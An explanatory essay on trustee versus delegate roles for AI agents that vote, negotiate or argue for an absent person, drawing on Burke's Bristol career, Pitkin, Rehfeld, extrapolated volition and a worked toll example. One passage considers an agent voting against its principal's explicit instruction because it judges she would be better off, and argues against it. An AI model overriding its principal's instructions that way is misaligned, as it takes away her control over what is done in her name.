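# Trustee versus delegate representation for AI agents that stand in for people

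## What does it mean for an AI agent to stand in for a person?

An AI representative is an AI system that votes, negotiates or argues in the place of a person who is absent. That person is its principal, the term lawyers and economists use for someone an agent acts for. Developers build today's AI representatives on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can interview someone, read a bill and argue a case in ordinary language. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, list proposals from 2005 onwards for software that would act as a citizen's political proxy, including César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy", which would pair each citizen with a digital twin. Nobody could test such proposals on any scale until language models improved.

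Political theorists developed the concept of representation with human representatives in mind, mostly legislators. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), in which to represent is to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains this as making citizens' voices, opinions and perspectives present in public policy-making. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett et al., 2025) applies nearly the same definition to software, with a proxy that takes part in a decision and so makes an absent individual's preferences present in it.

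A representative could make present a person's stated positions, values or interests. Suppose Maria has told her agent that she opposes a bridge toll because it would hurt low-paid commuters. Her opposition to the toll is a stated position, meaning what she has said she wants on a particular question. Her concern for low-paid commuters is a value, something she cares about for its own sake. The position follows from the value only when combined with her belief that the toll would hurt those commuters. Maria's interests are whatever would make her own life go better, whether or not she has noticed. If she drives over the bridge every day, she has an interest in a cheap crossing and another in a quick one, and she may have mentioned neither to the agent. Theorists disagree about whether a person's best interests are what she says she prefers or something an outsider could establish by an objective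 standard. Pitkin relied on objective interests but, according to an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, never adequately explained how to identify them.

A delegate does what the principal has said, or would now say if asked. A trustee uses its own judgment about what is best for those it represents, largely without the binding instructions, called mandates, that a delegate works under. In parliaments the dispute between the two views dates back at least to Edmund Burke's speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774, and a parliamentary trustee often judges what is good for the whole nation. The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld objected in 2009 that the traditional contrast conflates whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment it relies on and how far it responds to the threat of sanctions. An AI representative with a single principal works for her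 and not for the nation, and the difference between a delegate and a trustee in its case is whose judgment decides.

### Predicting and advising

A program does not represent Maria merely by forecasting how she would vote. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that use language models to simulate individuals or whole populations in order to test hypotheses and proposals. The people being simulated cannot see, sanction or correct what the model produces in their place.

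Jarrett and colleagues give prediction a much more central role. They define digital representation as a simulation of someone's behaviour that leads to the same collective outcome as the person's own participation would have done. This definition gives researchers something to measure, but it assumes that an agent does its job when it does what the person would have done. That looks wrong in commerce, where a purchasing manager who always gives in too early is not helped by an agent that does the same. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, judges an agent with authority to negotiate by whether it advances its principal's economic interests, not by whether it bargains like a human. The study therefore scores agents against a game-theoretic equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what it knows and what the other side does.

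An agent still has to predict what its principal wants, often from little information. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees of the AI company chatted with its model Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and agents then traded books for them. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they knew too little about the people they were trading for.

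An adviser, unlike a representative, leaves the decision with the person. Many voters already use chatbots as advisers. Before the May 2026 local elections in the United Kingdom, nearly 5% had used one to decide how to vote and one in seven were open to it, according to Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*. The advice can be poor. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against it after popular chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the country's 15 parties. Voters can still reject bad advice before they vote, but they would lose that chance if an agent voted for them in their absence.

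Research on groups makes the same distinction. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts AI that assists a group, for example by guiding discussion or drafting a note of what members agree on, with AI that takes a member's place. The terms are used less consistently. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates in negotiations among several parties, uses "delegate" for any agent to which a person hands control. Such an agent could be either a delegate or a trustee in the older political sense, which is the sense that matters for Maria.

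### Voting, negotiating and arguing

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) makes the most sweeping proposal for agents that vote. Every citizen would have an AI agent designed and trained to reflect their opinions, ethical intuitions, political views, social attitudes and preferences about allocating resources. Together, the agents would process and vote on every bill, which no citizen has time to do, and Lavi regards this as a return to direct democracy. Owners would decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in. Lavi compares using an agent to hiring a lawyer rather than creating a political clone, since the agent is supposed to bring expertise that its owner lacks.

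This leaves open whether the agent is a delegate or a trustee. Voting "per its owner's preferences" sounds like what a delegate does, but an agent that applies a lawyer's expertise to a bill its owner has never read must often use its own judgment, as a trustee would. Lavi lets each owner's settings determine the mix of the two roles.

Lavi assumes that engineers will deal with errors and bias in language models, and considers the problems that would remain. The public can be capricious and easily manipulated, and agents that get their information from digital media could be manipulated too. Lavi proposes separate mechanisms for different levels of decision, much as a constitution protects some principles from shifts in opinion, and suggests that owners might each choose their agent's information sources. Digital voting also endangers the secret ballot. Lavi replies that armies and banks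 already trust their secrets to computers and that people care less about political anonymity than they once did, but this does little to reassure a voter who could lose her job over her views. Lavi's most pressing worry is that people in power would have to set up a system that takes that power away from them. Lavi's only reply is that developing the model at least gives it some chance of being adopted.

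Some groups vote repeatedly under rules that balance the results over time, but these rules work badly when members miss a round. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) describes models that learn an absent member's preferences from past votes and vote in that member's place.

AI agents have already traded real goods for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what bargaining style. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents never asked their principals for approval, which Anthropic does not recommend for real-world use. One agent bought a man the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how accurately the agent had modelled his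 taste, though he probably would not have bought a duplicate himself.

Anthis and colleagues built a simulated assembly in which agents argue for people. An agent interviews its principal about a question of AI policy, then joins a written discussion with other agents, which speak for personas (descriptions of people that a language model is told to answer as). Another agent drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion. In the main experiment, 746 people used this process to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. They also tried speaking in the discussion themselves, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves, but having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. In separate simulations without human participants,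 agents had more influence on the outcome when told to write at greater length or to cooperate less. A principal's influence may therefore depend on how she instructs her agent.

Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues run, combines arguing with voting. Each user's agent keeps a written memory of the user's views, writes an opinion on the question, and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a common position. By late May 2026, the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

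### Authorization and accountability

Pitkin distinguished two formal sides of representation, authorization and accountability. Authorization is how a representative gains its standing, usually through an election in the case of a member of parliament. Accountability is either the ability of the represented to punish a representative who fails to act as they wish, or the representative's responsiveness to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes clear that neither is a standard of good conduct. A politician can hold office legitimately and face the voters every four years but still serve them badly.

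Authorizing a software agent takes two steps. The principal has to grant the agent power to act on certain matters for a certain time, and the council, market or assembly then has to accept the agent's acts as the principal's own. Maria can take the first step by telling her agent to vote on the toll. She doesn't control the second, and Anthropic notes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. The principal's grant can also be minimal. A Habermolt user may set the agent to run at regular intervals, and the agent then chooses which open deliberations to join, so the user may be unaware of most of the discussions it contributes to.

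An audience sometimes treats a party as speaking for others although nobody elected or appointed it, which the philosopher Wendy Salkin calls audience conferral and insists is not a form of authorization. Software could acquire standing in the same way. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI personas that estimate how abstaining voters would have voted, to learn whether such representatives could repair elections with low turnout. Its 363 scenarios are drawn from national elections and from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. If an electoral authority counted the estimates as votes, it would be treating the personas as speaking for abstainers who had not authorized them. The paper grants that abstainers often have legitimate reasons. Abstaining can also send a political message, which counting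 an estimated vote would erase even if the estimate were perfectly accurate.

Punishment is a poor way to hold software accountable. The threat of losing office works on a politician who wants to keep it, but there is little reason to expect the threat of deletion to make an agent vote more carefully. A principal can correct the agent, narrow its powers or replace it, and perhaps pursue the company that supplied it, but only if she notices that something went wrong. In two of the four parallel runs of Project Deal, Anthropic assigned some employees a weaker model without telling them. Agents on the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12, yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

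The political scientist Jane Mansbridge points to an older meaning of accountability, in which a representative gives an account of what it did and why. In the two-way version, principal and representative question each other and find out whether they still agree. An AI agent can do this well because it can keep a full record and answer questions at any hour. But a language model can also write a plausible reason for almost any vote, so the principal needs the record as well as the explanation. Mansbridge adds that a principal who picks a representative with aims like her own can spend less effort monitoring it afterwards. Maria would therefore start by carefully choosing which model to use and what to tell it about herself, and then consider how to review or approve its decisions.

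### Maria's vote on the toll

Now suppose Maria has authorized her agent to vote on the toll and the council accepts its vote. During the debate, the agent hears evidence that rebates would protect low-paid commuters from the cost. Maria has not heard it and has given no instructions about rebates, and nobody can reach her before the vote.

A delegate votes against the toll because Maria said she was against it, and as far as anyone can tell she would say the same now, since she hasn't heard the evidence. The delegate may question the speaker about the rebates and report the evidence to Maria afterwards, but the evidence does not change its vote.

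A trustee checks whether the evidence is sound, whether the rebates would reach the commuters Maria has in mind, and whether a toll with rebates would be best for her, given what else she cares about. If the answers support the toll, it votes for it. It has then updated, meaning it has revised a position because of evidence its principal has not heard. Otherwise, it votes against the toll, and Maria could not tell it from a delegate by the voting record alone.

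## Should a representative be bound by instructions?

Maria's agent could vote either way on the toll and reasonably claim to be serving her. Members of parliament have faced the same conflict for centuries. They have mostly argued about whether the people who send a representative may instruct him how to vote, and whether he has to obey. Edmund Burke, an Irish-born writer and politician, gave the best-known answer in a short speech on 3 November 1774 to the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to the House of Commons.

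### Burke's speech at Bristol

Bristol was the kingdom's second city and lived largely on trade with North America and the West Indies. It had about 5,000 voters, the third-largest electorate in the country, according to *Bristol and Burke* (P. T. Underdown, 1961). A local radical society had tried to instruct the city's two previous members to support parliamentary reform. When that failed, the society adopted its own candidate, the New York merchant Henry Cruger. After 23 days of voting, Cruger came first and Burke second, 251 votes ahead of the next candidate. Cruger told the crowd that voters had a right to instruct their members and that he would follow their directions. Burke then explained why he disagreed.

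Much of Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* would have pleased Cruger. Burke thought a member should stay in close touch with his constituents, give great weight to their wishes and always put their interest before his own, but should not let them dictate his vote.

Burke argued that a representative owes voters his judgment as well as his effort, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Similarly, a doctor who prescribed whatever a patient asked for would fail the patient. Burke added that a representative's judgment is a trust from Providence, not from the voters or the law, and that he must answer for abusing it. On this view, voters could not release him from the duty to use his judgment. Burke did not discuss what voters should do about a representative whose judgment is worse than their own.

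Instructions also settle the decision before the discussion begins. Cruger held that a member's will should give way to the will of the voters. Burke replied that this would be harmless if lawmaking were a matter of will, but he thought it was a matter of reason. If members arrive with their votes fixed, nothing said in the House can change the outcome, and one set of men deliberates while another decides. This matters more when the question depends on facts and forecasts that debate can improve, such as whether a tax would ruin a trade, than when it depends mostly on what people want, such as which day to hold a fair.

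Burke also objected that the people who reached the conclusion might be three hundred miles from the people who heard the arguments. His concern here was ignorance, and a fast enough postal service would remove much of it.

Burke's last argument would apply even to perfectly informed voters. Parliament, he said, is the deliberative assembly of one nation with one interest, not a "congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests", each defending its own side. The man Bristol elects therefore becomes a member of Parliament, not a member of Bristol, and he must not promote any interest of the city that conflicts with the real good of everyone else. Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), explains that interests, for Burke, are objective and "unattached". They exist whether or not anyone feels them, so a member can discover them by study without asking the people concerned.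 She also warns that Burke seems to have had no consistent doctrine of representation, and that the elitist and national view is only the most familiar of several.

Near the end of the speech Burke told the voters that he thought it scarcely possible they would ever differ over instructions.

### What happened to Burke at Bristol

Burke and his Bristol constituents disagreed within four years. At first he served them well. Six merchants asked him to change a law that put a heavy duty on American maize, and he got an amending act through Parliament and received a public letter of thanks. Policy towards the American colonies was harder, because the city was divided. In January 1775, Burke sent the Society of Merchant Venturers, a body of the city's leading merchants, a draft of a strongly worded petition against the government's policy. The society adopted it only at a second meeting, which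 included non-members to secure a majority for Burke. Cruger's supporters sent a milder petition from their own public meeting. That September, the government's supporters met to adopt a loyal address directed largely against the colonists. A member who wanted to obey his constituents in 1775 would first have had to choose among these groups.

The serious quarrel came in 1778, when Burke supported bills to relax restrictions on Irish trade. Bristol's merchants believed that Irish competition in the colonial trade would badly hurt them. Underdown describes petitions, deputations to Parliament and circular letters to every city and borough in the kingdom. Burke's friends in Bristol warned him of the effect, but he declined to visit and instead wrote letters lecturing his constituents on the moral issues. The episode is awkward for his argument about distance, because the merchants' wishes reached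 London in good time and his reasons reached Bristol, yet neither side gave way.

Two more disputes followed in 1780, over Burke's support for relieving Roman Catholics from harsh penal laws and for a bill that would have let judges, rather than creditors, decide how to enforce judgments for debt. Creditors could then keep a debtor in prison indefinitely. Burke did try to meet the city's objections to the debtors' bill, and asked its sponsor for a week's delay to do so. The Speaker's illness extended the delay to two weeks, anti-Catholic riots then stopped ordinary business, and the bill died. Burke later told the voters that his respect for them had caused the loss of the bill, and that he regretted it.

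Edmund Burke told voters at Bristol on 6 September 1780, "I did not obey your instructions." He was giving a long defence of his record, printed in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke*. He said he had followed truth and nature, and had served the voters' interest against their opinions. He argued that a representative should look to "such opinions as you and I must have five years hence". On Ireland, he thought events had already proved him right. Parliament had refused modest concessions, the Irish had raised forty thousand armed men without the Crown's permission, and Parliament had then surrendered almost everything.

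The five-year standard asks a representative to forecast what his principals will come to think. This is demanding because the forecast can be wrong, and nobody can check it until long after the vote. Mansbridge's "anticipatory representation" is a more ordinary version, in which politicians act on what they expect voters to reward at the next election. Burke was looking further ahead. His defence had also changed. In 1774 he had said that a member must put the nation's good above Bristol's, but he later said that he had served Bristol's own interest all along. Both claims may have been true of Irish trade, but a representative who can appeal to whichever standard suits the case can almost always find an excuse.

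Burke had not been to Bristol for four years and had almost no election organisation. He did so badly on the first day of the poll that he withdrew, and his patron Lord Rockingham found him a seat at Malton, a borough Rockingham controlled. A modern editor of Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* says he could not win because his independence had angered too many voters. Underdown mainly blames Burke's failure to work with Cruger, in Parliament or at Bristol. Opposition also looked unpatriotic in wartime, and the war had bankrupted or impoverished many of his backers. The disputes over Ireland, the debtors and the Catholics only made his defeat certain.

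Underdown's account is more convincing, because Cruger lost too, and heavily, even though he had promised to obey instructions. The 1780 poll is therefore weak evidence of what Bristol thought about instructions. Cruger's career also weakens the idea that a promise of obedience makes a representative safe. During the war he gave the War Office information about America and drew a government pension of £500 a year, and it is unclear whether even Burke knew.

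### The case for binding instructions

Cruger had offered voters a mild version of the imperative mandate, which Hvid (2024) defines as citizens' right to give politicians binding instructions and to recall those who do not comply. The mandate began in the Middle Ages, when towns sent men to assemblies such as the Cortes of the Spanish kingdoms. Massimiliano Tomba's essay *Who's Afraid of the Imperative Mandate?* (2018) explains that it made sense then because no single state monopolised power. Many municipalities and assemblies each had their own authority, and a delegate carried the decision of one such body to another.

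Modern states rarely allowed such mandates. The French National Assembly disregarded them in 1789, and the constitution of 1791 banned them on the ground that each deputy represents the whole nation rather than the department that elected him. Radicals in Paris, Jean-François Varlet among them, revived the idea within two years. It returned in the Paris Commune of 1871 and in the German workers' councils, Lenin endorsed it, and the Zapatistas in Mexico use it today. Tomba also finds it in recent populist movements, as a response to the crisis of representative democracy.

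Jean-Jacques Rousseau had made the central argument for binding instructions in *The Social Contract* (1762), twelve years before Burke's speech. The English think they are free, he wrote, but they are free only while they are electing members of Parliament. Voters govern themselves only if they have a say in the laws that bind them. If a member may vote against what they have decided, they choose only who will decide for them, and he rules them until the next election. Even if he rules them well, they are not governing themselves, just as they would not be under a good king. Burke's claim to have served Bristol's interest against its opinions makes the problem worse, because the member himself judges what that interest is, and any politician could defend any vote the same way.

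Supporters of the mandate also answer Burke's complaint that instructions come before the discussion. In a system of local assemblies, the people who will have to live with the result have already discussed the question. Burke gave no reason why only the debate at Westminster should count. Although the town has not heard the evidence from other towns, the members at Westminster have not heard the town's debate either.

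Recall lets voters act against a disobedient representative without waiting for an election. Hvid complains that political theorists looking for a remedy for elitism have largely ignored the imperative mandate. Many have turned instead to citizens' assemblies, whose supporters usually want them only to advise. James Madison, a main designer of the United States Constitution, gave another reason for caution about free representatives when he warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Madison as the thinker most closely associated with the delegate view, though he opposed a constitutional right to instruct representatives. He relied instead on a large and varied population to dilute the effects of bad representation.

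There are strong practical objections to binding instructions. A delegate with strict instructions cannot accept a compromise, or respond to a proposal that nobody at home foresaw, without going back to ask. If enough delegates have conflicting mandates, there may be no measure that a majority of them can vote for. A town of thousands must also first decide on its instructions, which could let a small organised group like the Merchant Venturers speak for everybody.

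Most democracies have sided with Burke. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, lists bans on the imperative mandate in the constitutions of Italy, France, Germany, Spain and Moldova. Its *Report on the Recall of Mayors and Local Elected Representatives* repeats the conclusion of Venice Commission (2009) that the ban must remain a "cornerstone of European democratic constitutionalism". The 2009 report cites Burke's speech and argues similarly that members represent the nation as well as their local voters, and that the nation's will differs from the local will and is superior to it. In practice, many members still vote on instructions from their party, and PACE (2016), a report from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, concedes that party discipline may amount to a kind of imperative mandate.

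### How far a representative may depart from the represented

Pitkin named this dispute the mandate-independence controversy. She concluded that "both sides are right" insofar as the dispute concerns the meaning of the word "representation". The people represented must be present in what the representative does, yet they are also absent, or they would not need a representative. Representatives do not act for others if they only relay messages or if they disregard the people they represent.

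Copying what the principal would do doesn't settle the dispute between trustee and delegate. Pitkin imagines representing a man called Jones at a conference on finance because Jones is bad with figures. Jones himself would panic and probably decide wrongly, so a representative who copied him would defeat the purpose of sending one. An agent that copied the purchasing manager who always gives in too early would have the same problem. The representative must still choose between doing what Jones wants, as a delegate would, and doing what is good for him, as a trustee would.

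Pitkin describes a range of views between the two extremes, and each could serve as a setting for Maria's agent. The strictest agent acts only on explicit instructions and treats any discretion as a failure. A second uses some discretion, but consults Maria before doing anything new or controversial and then either obeys or gives up the job. A third acts as it thinks she would want until it hears from her. A fourth does what it thinks best except where it has made her a promise, and a fifth makes no promises. When the evidence about rebates comes up, the second agent has to message Maria and wait. The third votes against the toll, since that is its best guess at what she would say, and the fourth may vote for it.

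Pitkin sets outer limits without choosing between these settings. The representative must act in the principal's interest, and the principal must be capable of action and judgment and not object to what the representative does in his name. The representative need not be carrying out an actual wish, but wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". The representative and principal must not be in serious and persistent conflict. When they do conflict, Pitkin holds, the representative owes an explanation of why the principal's wishes are not in line with the principal's interest. These limits allow one surprising vote, but not a long run of votes against what the principal wants, even if each turns out well. Burke was good at explaining himself, but by 1780 he and Bristol had been in conflict over various issues for two years.

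Pitkin thinks that, within those limits, people choose a position according to their wider view of politics, including what kinds of questions politics deals with and how able the rulers are compared with the ruled. That leaves much to settle about AI agents, and the limits are also harder to apply to them. A principal who never learns how her agent voted will not object to the vote, so her silence is much weaker evidence of consent than the silence of Burke's constituents, who could read his speeches in print. Some users of Habermolt are in roughly this position.

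### Whose good, whose judgment, and how responsive?

Burke's trustee aims at the good of the nation, relies on his own judgment and does not change course because voters threaten to remove him. The traditional delegate aims at the good of his district, relies on its voters' judgment and worries about re-election. Rehfeld argues that these three features can vary independently. A representative may aim at the good of all or of a part, rely on his own judgment or someone else's, and be more or less responsive to sanctions, usually the prospect of losing an election. These options combine to give eight types of representative, and "trustee" and "delegate" traditionally cover only two of them.

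The table applies the eight types to the toll. Threats are unlikely to affect software, so responsiveness here means that the agent changes what it does when Maria complains.

| Whose good | Whose judgment | Responsiveness | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole city's | The agent's | Less | Votes for what it judges best for the city, whatever Maria's complaints (Burke's trustee) |
| The whole city's | The agent's | More | Judges what is best for the city, but adjusts when Maria complains |
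| The whole city's | Maria's | Less | Applies the view of the city's good that Maria gave at the start, and ignores later complaints |
| The whole city's | Maria's | More | Applies Maria's view of the city's good, and adjusts when she complains |
| Maria's | The agent's | Less | Votes for what it judges best for Maria, whatever her complaints |
| Maria's | The agent's | More | Judges what is best for Maria, but adjusts when she complains |
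| Maria's | Maria's | Less | Applies the view of her own good that Maria gave at the start, and ignores later complaints |
| Maria's | Maria's | More | Applies Maria's view of her own good, and adjusts when she complains (the traditional delegate) |

An agent that relies on someone else's judgment is not necessarily relying on Maria's. A member of parliament who votes as his party tells him relies on the party's judgment, and an agent could similarly rely on the judgment of a campaign group or the company that built it.

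Separating the questions helps when a person instructs an agent to use its own judgment, a case that the traditional terms make confusing. Suppose Maria tells her agent, "Listen to the debate, then vote for whatever you conclude is best for low-paid commuters, even if that means supporting the toll." The agent hears the evidence about rebates, finds it sound and votes for the toll. The vote goes against her stated position on the toll but follows her instruction exactly. She chose the aim, told the agent to use its own judgment in pursuing it, and can withdraw the instruction tomorrow. Her agent is a trustee on the toll because she gave it that mandate.

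Maria could also say, "Vote against the toll whatever you hear." An agent that supported the toll anyway, because it was sure she would be better off, would be claiming the kind of authority Burke claimed. Burke could say that his judgment was a trust from Providence, which the voters had not given him and could not take away. Any right a software agent has to use its judgment on Maria's behalf comes only from her, so it should follow her instruction to stop using it, at least if she understood what she was ruling out.

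Most principals will not have given either instruction, since few people would think to mention how far an agent should trust its own judgment. The developer could have the agent ask during the opening interview. This would add only one question, and the agent would not have to infer its role.

Rehfeld's scheme holds preferences fixed, so it does not cover whether a position may change during the discussion. That choice is independent of the others. An agent could decide by its own judgment before the debate that the toll is bad for Maria, then hear the evidence on rebates without reconsidering. Another agent could leave every decision to Maria, report the evidence to her during the debate, and switch its vote when she changes her mind, without using any judgment of its own about the toll.

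### Burke's premises and AI agents

Burke's objection about distance is much weaker when the agent can reach the principal by phone. Maria's agent could send her the evidence on rebates from the council's debate, and she might answer before the vote, having heard the argument. But her attention is still limited, and if she had to rule on each new piece of evidence, she would be doing the work she had handed over. On small questions, either someone who hasn't heard the arguments must still decide, or the agent must.

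Messaging also makes Maria dependent on how her agent words the question. Similarly, Burke wrote the first draft of the petition that Bristol's merchants then sent to Parliament. An agent that writes "Rebates will now protect low-paid commuters, so shall I support the toll?" has largely given her the answer. A fairer message would also include how reliable the evidence is and what the other side said about it.

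The complaint that instructions come before the discussion applies only where there is a discussion. An agent that fills in an absent member's vote in a routine ballot hears no arguments, so it loses nothing by deciding in advance. Fixed votes would be a bigger drawback in an assembly like the one Anthis and colleagues simulated, where agents argue over a draft, but how big depends on how the principal words the mandate. If Maria instructs her agent to oppose any toll that low-paid commuters would end up paying, it can look for amendments that meet her condition, and a rebate might do so without anyone overriding her. If she instructs it simply to vote no, it can still report facts and question speakers, but no amendment will change its vote.

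Burke's belief in a single common interest applies least well to AI agents. He was speaking as a member of a national parliament, and the European bans on the imperative mandate rest on the same idea that each member represents the whole nation, whereas Maria's agent represents only Maria. A toll takes money from some people and gives others a faster crossing, and there may be no version that is best for everyone. In Project Deal, the buyer's and seller's agents had opposite goals on price, so an agent that bargains may need different rules from one that deliberates.

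Members of an assembly can exchange reasons without assuming that everyone wants the same thing. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati describes representatives as advocates who share their constituents' commitment to a cause but keep some independent judgment about how to pursue it. Their main activity is to disagree on their constituents' behalf. The theorist Melissa Williams gives a reason to be wary of anyone who claims to know the common good. She argues that a long history of betrayal gives African Americans good grounds for distrusting white representatives and the institutions they serve in.

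Simulations by Anthis and colleagues suggest that an agent may also leave its own principal worse off if it aims at the general good while other agents press their principals' claims. Maria may still want her agent to put the city first, as many people do when they vote, but she should be the one to choose that aim.

Burke's case for letting representatives use their own judgment is strongest where they know more than the principal. An agent that has read the traffic studies may well know more about tolls than Maria does, but it doesn't know better than she does how much she cares about commuters compared with, say, clean air. Burke also argued in 1780 that obedience would spoil a representative's character, because men who grovelled to voters would never stand up to the Crown. Similarly, training a language model to agree with its user might also make it give way to other people's agents.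 We would need experiments to find out, because Burke's argument was about human nature.

An agent's "mature judgment" comes from its training. The developer chose the texts it learned from and the kinds of answer that training rewarded, and Maria had no part in either. Burke's opinions had a source too. He was the chief spokesman of Lord Rockingham's party, and Underdown reads the Bristol speech as a statement of that party's policy. But Bristol's voters knew which side he was on and could read his pamphlets and parliamentary speeches before they chose him, whereas a language model's leanings are harder to see from the outside.

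The number of principals also matters. Burke expected good decisions from "the general reason of the whole", which assumes that members judge differently and correct one another's mistakes in debate. If most of the agents in an assembly run on the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes and catch fewer of them. If that model overrated rebates, Maria's agent and those of a thousand other people would vote for the toll after being told to oppose it.

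## What can an agent revise and still speak for the person?

Maria might tell her agent to stick to her views to avoid surprises, but that instruction is ambiguous because her view on the toll has several parts. She cares about low-paid commuters, cares about them more than she cares about traffic, believes the toll would hurt them, and thinks voting against it is the way to protect them. An agent could revise any one of these and leave the rest alone, so she would need to say which ones she wants it to keep.

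### The toll in numbers

A simple scoring model separates the parts. Suppose Maria cares only about fairness to low earners (weight 0.7) and traffic (weight 0.3) in this decision. The toll scores +1 on traffic. On fairness, it scores −1 if it hurts low earners and +0.5 if it doesn't, because the revenue would pay for buses. Keeping the bridge free scores zero, so the agent votes for the toll if the toll's weighted total is above zero.

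Maria thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the toll would hurt low earners. The toll's expected score on fairness is therefore 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7, and its weighted total is 0.7 × (−0.7) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.19. The agent votes against it, as she asked.

Then the agent hears the evidence about rebates and revises a belief about the facts, lowering the probability of harm to 0.3. The expected score on fairness rises to +0.05 and the total to +0.335, so the agent votes for the toll.

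The agent could instead revise the means. Suppose the rebates prove unworkable, and the agent proposes amending the toll to exempt low-paid drivers. Those drivers would keep using the bridge, so the amended toll scores only +0.8 on traffic, but its probability of hurting low earners is 0.3, which gives a total of +0.275. The agent still thinks the original toll is a bad idea and would vote against it, but it has found a better way to get what Maria wants.

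A speaker might also persuade the agent that Maria puts too much weight on fairness. If the agent lowers that weight to 0.5 and raises the weight of traffic to 0.5, the toll scores +0.15 even though the probability of harm is still 0.8. Or the agent might decide that quiet streets matter for their own sake, although Maria has never shown interest in them. If it gives quiet a weight of 0.2, shrinks the other two weights in proportion and scores the toll at +1 for quiet, the toll's total score is +0.048.

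| What the agent revises | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Maria's stated position | −0.19 |
| A belief about the facts | Probability of harm falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | +0.335 |
| The choice of means | Amendment exempts low-paid drivers | +0.275 |
| The weighing of values | Weight of fairness falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | +0.15 |
| The values themselves | Quiet streets enter with a weight of 0.2 | +0.048 |

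Each revision leads the agent to vote for some kind of toll. New evidence and a better amendment don't change what Maria cares about or how much, but the other two revisions do. A small change in the weights is enough to produce a vote for the toll. If the probability of harm is 0.8, the agent votes for it whenever the fairness weight is below about 0.59. An agent that promised to keep Maria's values but not their weights would be promising very little, because most political disputes are about how to trade off things that nearly everyone values to some degree.

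Maria never told her agent how much weight to give fairness. The agent estimated 0.7, which may be wrong. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested two ways of conveying preferences to an AI agent that would later choose between lotteries on a person's behalf. Each subject made 13 such choices and then wrote a prompt describing their preferences. One agent received the choices and another received the prompt. About half the subjects conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did better with the prompt, and for the rest it made no difference. An agent that reads Maria's past votes may therefore estimate different weights than one that relies on what she says.

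If her agent lowers the fairness weight because it finds that it misread her, it is correcting its own mistake, but lowering it because a speaker at the council made a moving case for motorists changes what her vote represents. The weight changes by the same amount in both cases, so the agent's record needs to include the reason.

### Extrapolated volition

People often go beyond a friend's literal request without feeling that they have overruled the friend. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. His helper knows it is in box B. Handing over box A would do what Fred said without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, calls what Fred actually picks his "decision" and what he would want with better knowledge his "volition".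 Extrapolation means working out the volition from what the helper knows about Fred and the world.

The essay is about what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity. It proposes that the AI start from what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where the results agree strongly enough across people, which is what "coherent" means here. An agent with one principal can ignore the need for agreement across people, but it still has to decide how far to extrapolate from that person's current wishes in the same ways.

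Knowing more changes Fred's belief about the boxes. Thinking faster can change the means. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple one with three ropes and a teddy bear. Becoming the person one wishes to be can change the weights or the values themselves. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition.

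*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives three directions for extrapolating what a single person wants: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better self-understanding. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes might stop if they saw how much of the idea came from bitterness towards people who wear them. Considering more arguments is the most open-ended direction, because a person can learn a fact from an argument, find a better plan, or come to care more or less about something. An agent that asks what Maria would think "after hearing the arguments" has not yet ruled out any of the revisions in the table.

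Yudkowsky defines the distance of an extrapolation as how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. Revising a person's values can involve a shorter distance than revising their factual beliefs. Maria might need a course in statistics to follow a traffic model, yet she might accept at once that her agent should ignore her grudge against suburban drivers, if she already wishes she didn't have it.

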